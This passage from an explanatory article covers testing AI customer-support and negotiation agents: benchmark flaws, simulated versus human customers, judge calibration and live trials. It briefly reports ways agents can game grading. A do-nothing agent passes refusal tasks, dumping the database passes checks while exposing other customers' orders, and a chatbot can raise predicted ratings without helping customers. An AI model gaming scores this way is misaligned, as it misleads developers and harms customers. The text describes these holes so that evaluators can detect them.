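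The agent also took the right action with the wrong details, such as an incorrect item, in 39.0% of tasks with the second American group and 25.2% with the first. This suggests that it misunderstood some customers, but the groups differed in both race and dialect, so the study can't show that dialect was the cause. Tests with simulated customers did not reveal the problem. Their outcome gap was 20.3 points for the second group and 11.7 for the first.

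Across all the Americans, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks it had never solved with a simulator, and in 39.0% of attempts at tasks it had solved 60% of the time with one. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulators make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. Part of the difference on the hardest tasks may be chance, because they sorted the tasks by only five simulated attempts each. An agent that can solve a task 20% of the time will fail all five attempts about a third of the time.

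The results also depended on which model simulated the customer. On the full set of shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a developer switched from the first simulator to the second between tests, an unchanged agent would seem to have improved by about nine percentage points.

An agent's success rate can also depend on the language it is tested in. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) translated tau-bench into Japanese and replaced the American names, addresses and airports with Japanese ones. On 41 airline tasks whose content had not needed repair, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 95.1% of the time in English and 85.4% in Japanese. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, fell from 82.9% to 52.8%. The Japanese test also used a different simulated customer, which may explain part of the drop. Still, a company with Japanese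 customers shouldn't rely on an agent's English score.

### When the test is wrong

Some of the failures in these experiments come from faults in tau-bench. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned nothing. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent based on GPT-4o. In the airline tasks it passed, the customer asks for something the airline must refuse, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes.

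They also found that an agent could pass 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks by printing the entire database. The program checks only whether the reply contains the right information. An agent that did this with a real customer would reveal other people's orders.

Other tests share tau-bench's problem. Zhu and colleagues applied a checklist to ten popular tests of AI agents. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended skill or fail despite having it, and seven judged results in faulty ways. The checklist includes running a program that carries out the correct solution, which should pass every task, and investigating easy tasks that agents always fail. A developer can also run the silent agent and one that politely refuses every request, because a real agent's score of 50% is much less impressive if either of them scores 38%.

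Some of the answer keys were also wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a public leaderboard for AI agents, lists known problems with the grading or instructions in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. In some, the expected answer breaks the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a flight that the agent isn't allowed to cancel. The leaderboard therefore also offers a version with only the other 26 tasks.

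Zhou and colleagues used the original 165 tasks, including the faulty ones. People and simulators faced the same faults, so the faults affect the difference between them less than the success rates. The faults matter more for the finding that customers approved of 70.6% of the runs that scored 0, because a good conversation scores 0 whenever the answer key is wrong.

Later versions have repaired some of this. Sierra has added corrections from outside users to the airline, shop and telecoms tasks, and τ³-bench, a version released in March 2026, includes corrected tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. But Yano and colleagues checked the revised airline and shop tasks and found that about 10% were still invalid. In one kind of faulty task, the customer has several payment cards and the brief doesn't specify which to use, so the agent passes only if it happens to pick the card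 in the answer key. On the six airline tasks they repaired, GPT-5.6 Sol's successes rose from 5 to 14 out of 18 attempts.

The revised test also introduces a scoring problem. If an agent keeps returning empty replies or commands that the program can't read, the program treats this as a technical fault and leaves the attempt out of the score. An agent that succeeds 40 times, fails 10 times and returns nothing 50 times would therefore score 80% (40 out of 50), although only 40% of its customers got what they needed. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks under the official method but only 28.7% when Yano and colleagues counted these attempts as failures. For the strongest models the change was small.

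### Succeeding every time

Even a fair success rate doesn't show how consistent an agent is. If two customers have the same problem, the agent may solve one case and fail the other, because it chooses its words partly at random. Tau-bench therefore reports *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, then

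pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time gets through eight attempts in a row with probability 0.9^8, or 43%.

Pass^k is the chance that an agent solves a task in all k attempts, averaged over the tasks, so it depends on how failures are distributed across them. An agent with a 90% chance of solving each task has a pass^8 of 43%. An agent that always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth has the same average success rate, but its pass^8 is 90%. The second agent is easier to fix, since the developer can send that one kind of case to a human operator.

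According to Sierra, early agents based on models such as GPT-4 succeeded at fewer than half of the tasks when given one attempt, and at about a quarter of them in all eight attempts. If they had had a 50% chance of success at every task, they would have succeeded eight times in a row only 0.4% of the time, so their failures were evidently concentrated in particular tasks.

Pass^k is easy to confuse with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports both for Claude Sonnet 4 on the shopping tasks of a later version of tau-bench. The model succeeded in 74.6% of single attempts. Averaged over values of k from one to four, pass@k was 85.1% and pass^k was 54.0%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate four solutions and keep the one that works. A customer normally has only one conversation, so the chance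 of success on another attempt doesn't make up for a wrong refund.

The same arithmetic applies to rules that an agent must never break. If a purchasing agent stays within its price limit in 99% of calls, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 calls without exceeding the limit.

### Why a negotiation score needs an opponent

A negotiation agent's score means little without a description of its opponent, because the opponent's behaviour determines how much the agent can win. For example, the buyer trained on Amazon products earned far less against GPT-5.4 than against the seller it had practised with. Customer support is different because difficult and easy customers usually want the same refund.

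Suppose two agents are buying chairs. Each may pay up to £100 a chair, and the suppliers would accept £80, so the surplus is £20 a chair. Agent A closes 90% of its negotiations at an average of £90, and agent B closes 60% at an average of £85.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Deal rate | 90% | 60% |
| Buyer's share of the surplus in closed deals | 50% | 75% |
| Buyer's average gain per negotiation | £9 | £9 |
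| Supplier's average gain per negotiation | £9 | £3 |

If the company looks only at the closed deals, it will prefer agent B. Agent A has the higher deal rate, but an agent could also close nearly every deal by paying £100. The buyer's average gain is the same for both, even though agent B loses four deals in ten that would have benefited both sides. A company that needs the chairs should therefore look at the share of the surplus and the deal rate together.

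Which agent does better can also depend on the suppliers. For example, agent B might close 90% of its negotiations with patient suppliers and 30% with impatient ones, always at £85, while agent A does equally well with both. If half the suppliers are patient, the agents tie, as in the table. If 80% are patient, agent B gains £11.70 on average and agent A still gains £9. If only 20% are patient, agent B gains £6.30. A developer who tests with a single patient simulator would choose agent B even for a company whose suppliers are mostly impatient, where agent A would gain more.

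The money doesn't show how the suppliers felt, so the test report should also include their ratings of whether they felt misled or bullied and whether they would deal with the agent again. These ratings aren't enough on their own either, because paying £100 would raise them.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) supports keeping these measures apart. In the large competition it describes, AI agents negotiated with one another using instructions from the entrants. GPT-4.5 gave each set of instructions two scores from 0 to 100, one for its emphasis on warmth and one for its emphasis on dominance. Warmth was strongly associated with success. Dominance helped agents claim more value in the deals they closed but had no significant effect on other outcomes. If the organisers had looked only at the value claimed in closed deals, they might have missed much of the case for warmth.

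These are associations between instructions and results, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have planned their negotiations more carefully. Because agents negotiated on both sides, the competition also can't show whether warmth from a machine would work on a sales manager, who might take it as a sign that the agent will give in. The tests in which trained agents divided books, hats and balls with human partners provide more direct evidence about people, but the task was much simpler.

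A company can run a more realistic test by hiring professional salespeople to negotiate with the agent. It would give each seller a private lowest price and pay a bonus for every pound above it. Without the bonus, sellers might agree quickly just to finish. They should also be free to walk away and to try to trick the agent, since real suppliers will.

### Calibrating a judge on human ratings

People can't rate every test conversation, so the developer will still need an LLM judge to rate qualities such as clarity and tact. She first has to measure how the judge's ratings differ from people's ratings.

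A high rate of agreement can mislead if most of the human verdicts are favourable, as they were for Meituan's judge. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 filter out participants who hadn't played their role properly, they compared its decisions with those of one of the researchers on 51 conversations. The two agreed on 43, or 84%, but accepting every conversation would have given 78%. A common correction is *Cohen's kappa*,

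kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Given how often each rater accepted a conversation, they would agree on about 62% of conversations by chance. They actually agreed on 84%, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.6. A judge that accepted every conversation would get a kappa of 0.

The kind of mistake matters too. GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 conversations that the researcher accepted, and accepted 2 of the 11 that the researcher rejected. If GPT-5 tended to reject curt participants, its filtering would have made the remaining people look slightly more like simulators. A developer can check for this by reading the conversations on which GPT-5 and the researcher disagreed.

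For ratings on a scale, she can estimate the judge's average error and subtract it. Suppose the judge's ratings of 5,000 simulated conversations average 4.3 out of 5. She draws 200 of these conversations at random and has people rate them. If the judge's ratings for those 200 average 4.2 and the human ratings average 3.5, the judge's ratings are 0.7 too high on average, and the best estimate for all 5,000 is 4.3 − 0.7 = 3.6.

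This correction works only for the agent and the kind of conversation in the sample. Training can make an agent's replies longer or more polite, and the judge may rate such replies higher than people would. If it rates the old agent 0.7 too high and the new one 1.0 too high, a rise of 0.2 in its ratings means that people's ratings fell by 0.1. The developer should collect human ratings for both versions, and do so again after each major round of training. She should also check the judge's error separately for failed conversations, where overrating does the most damage.

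People who read transcripts miss some of what customers notice, so it is worth also asking participants in the human test for ratings and comparing the judge's ratings with those of both groups.

### A test plan

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks. A company could do this in six steps.

1. **Test the test.** Run the correct solution, a silent agent and an agent that refuses everything. Repair any task that gives the wrong result, and count empty replies as failures.
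2. **Simulate widely.** Run every task eight times with each of several simulators from different developers. Include curt customers, customers who withhold information and tools that fail. For negotiation, include patient, impatient and stubborn opponents that the agent did not face in training.
3. **Report the results separately.** Give the success rate for each simulator, pass^8 and the number of broken rules. For negotiation, give the surplus won, the deal rate and the partner's rating side by side.
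4. **Bring in people.** Choose easy and hard tasks from every part of the job, and recruit participants who resemble the company's customers in age, language and dialect. Assign them at random to the old and new versions without saying which is which.
5. **Calibrate the judge.** Compare its ratings with people's for both versions, and read the conversations in which the customer, the judge and the database disagree.
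6. **Check whether the conclusion holds.** If the new version wins with simulators and loses with people, trust the people and find out what the simulators missed.

The human test is too small to confirm modest improvements. With 40 tasks and ten participants per task for each version, each version would have 400 conversations. At a success rate near 64%, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the test could reveal a serious drop but couldn't confirm a gain of 3 points. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take roughly 4,400 conversations per version. Few companies will pay for that before a release, especially if a small share of their real customers could provide that many conversations within a week.

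## Measuring results in live use

T-Tech collected about 35,000 conversations in eight days when it tested its referral-bonus agent on real customers. It used a *randomized live trial*, which randomly assigns each customer to the old system or the new one while both are running. If a company instead switches all its customers to a new agent in March, it may find that more cases close without an operator, but this could be because a confusing promotion ended in February. In a randomized trial, the end of the promotion affects both groups alike.

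T-Tech randomized by customer, so a returning customer gets the same agent, and a bad first answer counts against the agent that gave it. Trials of tools for human staff may randomize the staff instead. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2025), for example, randomly gave some of Alibaba's after-sales workers an AI assistant. With that design, a returning customer might reach a worker from the other group, which makes repeat contact harder to attribute.

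### Choosing an agent on live traffic

In the nine-day first trial, Stoianov and colleagues divided 19,118 customers between the old scripted bot and four language-model agents. One agent ran on GPT-5.5, and the other three were T-Tech's own. T-Tech trained one of these to imitate filtered GPT-5.5 examples (SFT) and the other two with GRPO, one using the final reward and the other using an earlier reward for matching operators' style. Assessors then looked for critical errors in 800 conversations from each of the three T-Tech agents.

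| Agent | Closed without an operator | Operator time per customer | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old bot | 63.3% | baseline | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | −29.2% | – |
| SFT | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
| GRPO, style reward | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |
| GRPO, final reward | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |

GPT-5.5 closed the most conversations, but T-Tech wanted to control its running costs and avoid depending on an outside provider. Of T-Tech's own agents, the one trained with the final reward did best in every column. The assessors' percentages correspond to about 7 critical errors for this agent and 25 for SFT.

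The style agent's results show that offline tests can fail to predict live performance. T-Tech had sorted conversations into 15 scenarios, each with a template for the order of steps, the level of detail and the tone. In the style reward, following the template made up 70% of the helpfulness score, and addressing the customer's need made up 30%. Before the trial, a GPT-5.5 judge compared this agent's answers with the final agent's and preferred the style agent in 74.2% of 415 votes that weren't ties. The judge agreed reasonably well with people, with a kappa of 0.63 on 1,500 pairs that both had compared. But with real customers, the style agent closed a share of conversations 5.8 percentage points lower than the final agent did and saved operators less than half as much time.

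The trial doesn't prove that imitating operators' style is harmful, because the style agent's reward also used the older F1 formula and lacked the checks based on reviewers' comments. The offline judge had flagged errors in 23.5% of the style agent's text answers, compared with 8.6% for the final agent. Ranking the three trained agents by this error rate gave the same order as live automation, while intent match put SFT first and the final agent last. With only three agents, the match could be luck. The trial does show that relying on the offline comparison of style would have led to choosing the wrong agent.

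### Eight days against the old bot

An agent that wins a selection trial should be tested again, because it may have won partly by luck. T-Tech gave the final agent and the old bot 45% of eligible traffic each for eight days. The automation rate was 80.8% with the agent and 63.3% with the old bot, a gain of 17.5 points (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 18.8). In the first trial, the gain was 21.1 points. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two trials, so the mix of customers or some detail of the set-up probably changed.

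Operator time per customer fell by 30.4%, from 134 to 93 seconds. These averages include conversations that no operator handled. If operators spent time only on the conversations that weren't automated, those took about 299 seconds each with the old bot and 376 with the new agent. Operators received about half as many conversations with the new agent, but each took about a quarter longer, presumably because the agent had handled the easy ones. A company that planned its staffing from the automation rate alone would have too few operators.

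The trial compared complete systems, and the new agent had revised documents and a tool for finding missing applications, which the old bot lacked. It used the tool in only 2.0% of conversations, so the tool can account directly for at most 2 percentage points of the gain. The trial can't separate the effect of the documents from that of training, or show how much the reviewers' comments contributed. To measure the comments' contribution, T-Tech would have to test two agents that differed only in whether their reward included the checks based on those comments.

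### Customers who return and customers who give up

An agent can raise automation by getting rid of people, but many of them would soon be back, so T-Tech also measured repeat contact.

| Customer returned within | Old bot | New agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% | −3.7 points |
| 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% | −5.2 points |
| Five days | 42.7% | 39.8% | −2.9 points |

Repeat contact fell while automation rose, which is good evidence that the new agent wasn't merely closing conversations faster. But its advantage shrank between the second and fifth days, when the repeat-contact rate rose by 10.9 percentage points for the new agent and 8.6 for the old bot. Some returns may have been delayed instead of prevented, possibly because customers were told to wait. A customer told to allow three days would come back after the 48-hour count had ended if the problem remained.

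Neither measure alone gives the share of conversations that closed without an operator and weren't followed by a return. If both percentages cover all conversations, that share over 48 hours is between 51.9% and 71.1% for the new agent and between 29.2% and 63.3% for the old bot. The lower figures apply if every returning customer had been in an automated conversation, and the upper ones if as many as possible had spoken to an operator. The new agent is probably better, but the ranges overlap. A company with the original data can check by counting the conversations that meet both conditions.

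Repeat-contact figures don't include customers who give up. Their silence may even count as success. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a live test in which a session counted as automated if the customer didn't reply before a timeout. Any later message began a new session. By this measure, the system automated 45% of sessions.

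Some people who give up complain elsewhere, so a company should look for complaints outside its own support system. KRCU's *Consumer Handbook* (2026) reports figures from the Better Business Bureau, which collects complaints about North American companies. Complaints mentioning AI or automation rose from 22,351 in 2023 to 33,809 in 2025, and more than 90% of nearly 20,000 reviews mentioning AI since 2023 were negative. These figures can't be used as a failure rate, because few people write a review to praise a chatbot and more companies now use one.

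For referral bonuses, a better measure would be whether each eligible customer received the money. A program could check this a month later for everyone in both groups, including those who never wrote back.

### Five critical errors in 722 reviews

A customer may also leave happy with a wrong answer. To look for such cases, T-Tech asked trained assessors to read random samples of conversations from both groups without telling them which system had produced each one. An error category counted if at least three of five assessors chose it.

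The old bot made at least one error in 25.9% of its interactions, compared with 9.3% for the new agent. Most of the improvement came from a drop in actions unrelated to what the customer needed, from 17.1% to 1.5%. The old bot had only 20 scenarios and may often have started the wrong one. Irrelevant advice rose from 4.4% to 6.6%, although that could be due to chance.

Assessors separately reviewed 722 segments from the new agent's conversations and found critical errors in 0.7%, or about five segments (95% confidence interval: 0.3% to 1.6%). If a segment corresponds to one conversation, a million conversations would contain about 7,000 critical errors, with a 95% interval of 3,000 to 16,000. T-Tech would reach a million conversations in less than seven months at the trial's rate of about 4,900 eligible conversations a day.

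All of these figures are well below T-Tech's limit of 5%, but that limit would allow 50,000 critical errors per million conversations. The SFT agent also passed, with more than three times the final agent's rate. It would be better to base the limit on how many wrongly advised customers the company could find and compensate. The severity of each error matters too. T-Tech's agent can only look up information, so its errors are bad advice. The same rate would be harder to accept in an agent that sends refunds or signs contracts.

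Reviewing random conversations is a poor way to find rarer problems. If the agent reveals another customer's data once in 10,000 conversations, assessors would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If they read 722 and found none, the true rate could still be 0.4%, or 4,000 cases per million.

Reviewing suspicious conversations more often helps a company find errors, but it has to adjust for this when it estimates the overall error rate. Suppose a program flags 2,000 of 100,000 conversations because the agent quoted an amount that appears in no record. Assessors read 300 of these and find 60 errors, then read 700 of the others and find 2. That implies about 400 errors among the flagged conversations and 280 among the rest, for an overall rate of 0.68%. Dividing the 62 errors by the 1,000 reviews would give 6.2%, about nine times as high, because flagged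 conversations make up 30% of the sample but only 2% of all conversations.

The estimate for the unflagged conversations is still uncertain because it is based on only two errors. The true number of errors could be from about 80 to 1,000, and a company that reviewed only flagged conversations would miss all of them.

### Ratings that a model predicts

T-Tech's customers rated the new agent slightly lower on average than the old bot (4.38 compared with 4.45), and a slightly larger share of their ratings were negative (20.4% compared with 18.8%). Neither difference was statistically significant. But only about one conversation in ten produced a rating, and a rough calculation shows that the data can't rule out a rise of 4 percentage points in the share of negative ratings.

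The survey response rate also fell from 10.1% to 8.8%, probably not by chance. Random assignment makes the two groups of customers comparable, but those who answer the survey may still differ between the groups. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about satisfaction than about automation.

A model can fill in the missing ratings by predicting them from transcripts. Abdulhalim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions in a field experiment at a US software company (*International Journal of Research in Marketing*, summarised by Market Business News). Their model used the transcript and features such as interruptions and call length. Some human support agents received only their usual coaching, while others could also open a dashboard with daily predicted ratings. For some of those with the dashboard, it also showed the team's average.

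Offering the dashboard had little effect overall. Performance improved among agents who chose to look at it, but it improved less among those who also saw how they compared with colleagues. The improvement is hard to interpret because keen agents may be more likely both to look and to improve anyway. For example, suppose 40 of 100 agents open the dashboard and have an average score of 4.2, while the other 60 average 4.0. The overall average is 4.08. If agents without access also average 4.08, offering the dashboard has not changed the average, even though the agents who opened it score higher.

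The study also measured performance with the model's predicted ratings. An agent who learns from the dashboard that interruptions lower her score can raise it by interrupting less, whether or not her customers are happier. This risk is greater with a trained chatbot, which can pick up many more ways to raise the score in training than a person can by reading a dashboard. Three of the researchers were current or former employees of the company.

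Asking customers for ratings more often also causes problems. Market Business News' *Frequent rating requests can change how customers experience a service* describes eight studies and eight replications by Stephanie Hong and Ed O'Brien, with 16,311 participants. People who repeatedly rated an experience noticed small changes more, so their enjoyment fell faster when the experience got worse. A customer who has to rate every message may therefore become more annoyed by a slow refund.

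*Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (Fay and Kozehgaran, 2025) warns that companies that rely too much on ratings given right after a service may neglect what customers will care about most later. A company could instead survey a random sample of customers once, after the outcome is known, and use the model's predictions to choose which other conversations staff should read.

### What happens after the deal

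Many results of a negotiation appear after the call. A hotel may agree to a discount and cancel it the next morning. A supplier may deliver late, quote a higher price next year or stop selling to the company. Fliggy's live test counted price requests that ended in agreement, so it didn't measure how many hotels kept the new price or regretted it.

Later losses can cancel an early gain. Suppose a company buys 50 chairs a year from each of its suppliers. Its old agent pays £90 a chair and its new one pays £86, which saves £200 per supplier in the first year. In the second year, 10% of the suppliers refuse to deal with the new agent, so the company pays £100 a chair elsewhere. The rest raise their price to £93. With the old agent, every supplier would have stayed at £90. Averaged across all the original suppliers, the second year therefore costs an extra £185 per supplier, with £50 due to those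 who left and £135 due to those who stayed. This cancels almost all of the first year's saving, but a test that ended with the first deal would have recorded only the £200 gain.

To measure such effects, the company should assign each supplier to one agent and keep that assignment at the next renewal. If it reassigned suppliers for every negotiation, one who felt cheated by the new agent might punish the old one for it. Hotels in the same town may also discuss their negotiations with each other, so a platform such as Fliggy could assign whole districts to one agent.

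The analysis has to include suppliers who leave. If the company looks only at next year's contracts, the angriest suppliers will be missing and the new agent will seem to have done less damage than it did.

Sample size is another difficulty, since few companies have thousands of suppliers. If 10% of suppliers leave in one group of 100 and 15% in the other, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 percentage points, so the trial couldn't show whether the new agent had driven suppliers away. Cancellations within a month and each supplier's next opening quote are available sooner and can reveal smaller changes.

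### When to roll back

After its trial, T-Tech monitored the agent for about five weeks. Over four full weeks, the automation rate ranged from 84.4% to 87.8%, and average satisfaction ranged from 4.08 to 4.10. Assessors recorded errors of any severity in 1,644 of 13,615 reviewed consultations (12.1%), compared with 9.3% in the trial.

Satisfaction was about 0.3 points lower than in the trial, a much bigger difference than that between the agent and the old bot. The agent may have become worse, or customers may have had more to complain about that month. Stoianov and colleagues warn that traffic and review samples may have changed, so these figures can't show which explanation is right.

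Keeping a small random group of customers on the old system would make it easier to measure the new system's effect. At T-Tech's volume, 5% of eligible traffic would provide about 7,000 conversations a month, enough to measure a difference in repeat contact to within about 1.1 points. However, these customers would probably get worse service.

A company can also intervene during a conversation. *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes a system at Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in which an algorithm flagged AI chats at high risk of failure and a worker took them over. Workers could also step in on their own. Taobao let the AI handle fewer than 10% of chats, and tested the system in a 17-day randomized trial with 647 workers. A company would see signs of trouble in a sudden rise in takeovers days before it saw them in repeat contact.

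If the company checks a measure every day and reacts to any result that chance would produce one day in 20, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. It should set its limits before release and make them wide enough that ordinary variation rarely crosses them. For example, it could review 700 random conversations a week and roll back if it finds 12 or more critical errors. At T-Tech's rate of 0.7%, this rule would cause a false alarm about once every four years. If the true rate rose to 2%, the company would have about a 74% chance of noticing in the first week.

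For some failures, one confirmed case is enough. The following limits would suit a company with roughly T-Tech's traffic. A company with fewer conversations would need longer periods.

| What to monitor | Compare with | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosures of another customer's data; confirmations with no matching log entry | Zero | Disable the action involved after one confirmed case |
| Critical errors in 700 random reviews a week | The rate in the trial | Roll back at 12 or more |
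| Repeat contact within five days | Customers still on the old system | Roll back if clearly higher over a month |
| Chats that staff have to take over | The previous few weeks | Undo the latest change if the number jumps |
| Ratings after the outcome; outside complaints | Customers on the old system; earlier complaints | Read the conversations and roll back if the agent is at fault |
| Cancelled deals and lost suppliers | Suppliers still dealing with the old agent or staff | Stop new negotiations and review the agent's claims |

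A rollback can be partial. If the errors all concern delayed bonuses, the company can send those cases to operators and leave the rest with the agent. But operators need enough spare time to take them. A company that has cut its support staff to match an automation rate of 80% may have too few operators to handle all the cases if it switches the agent off.
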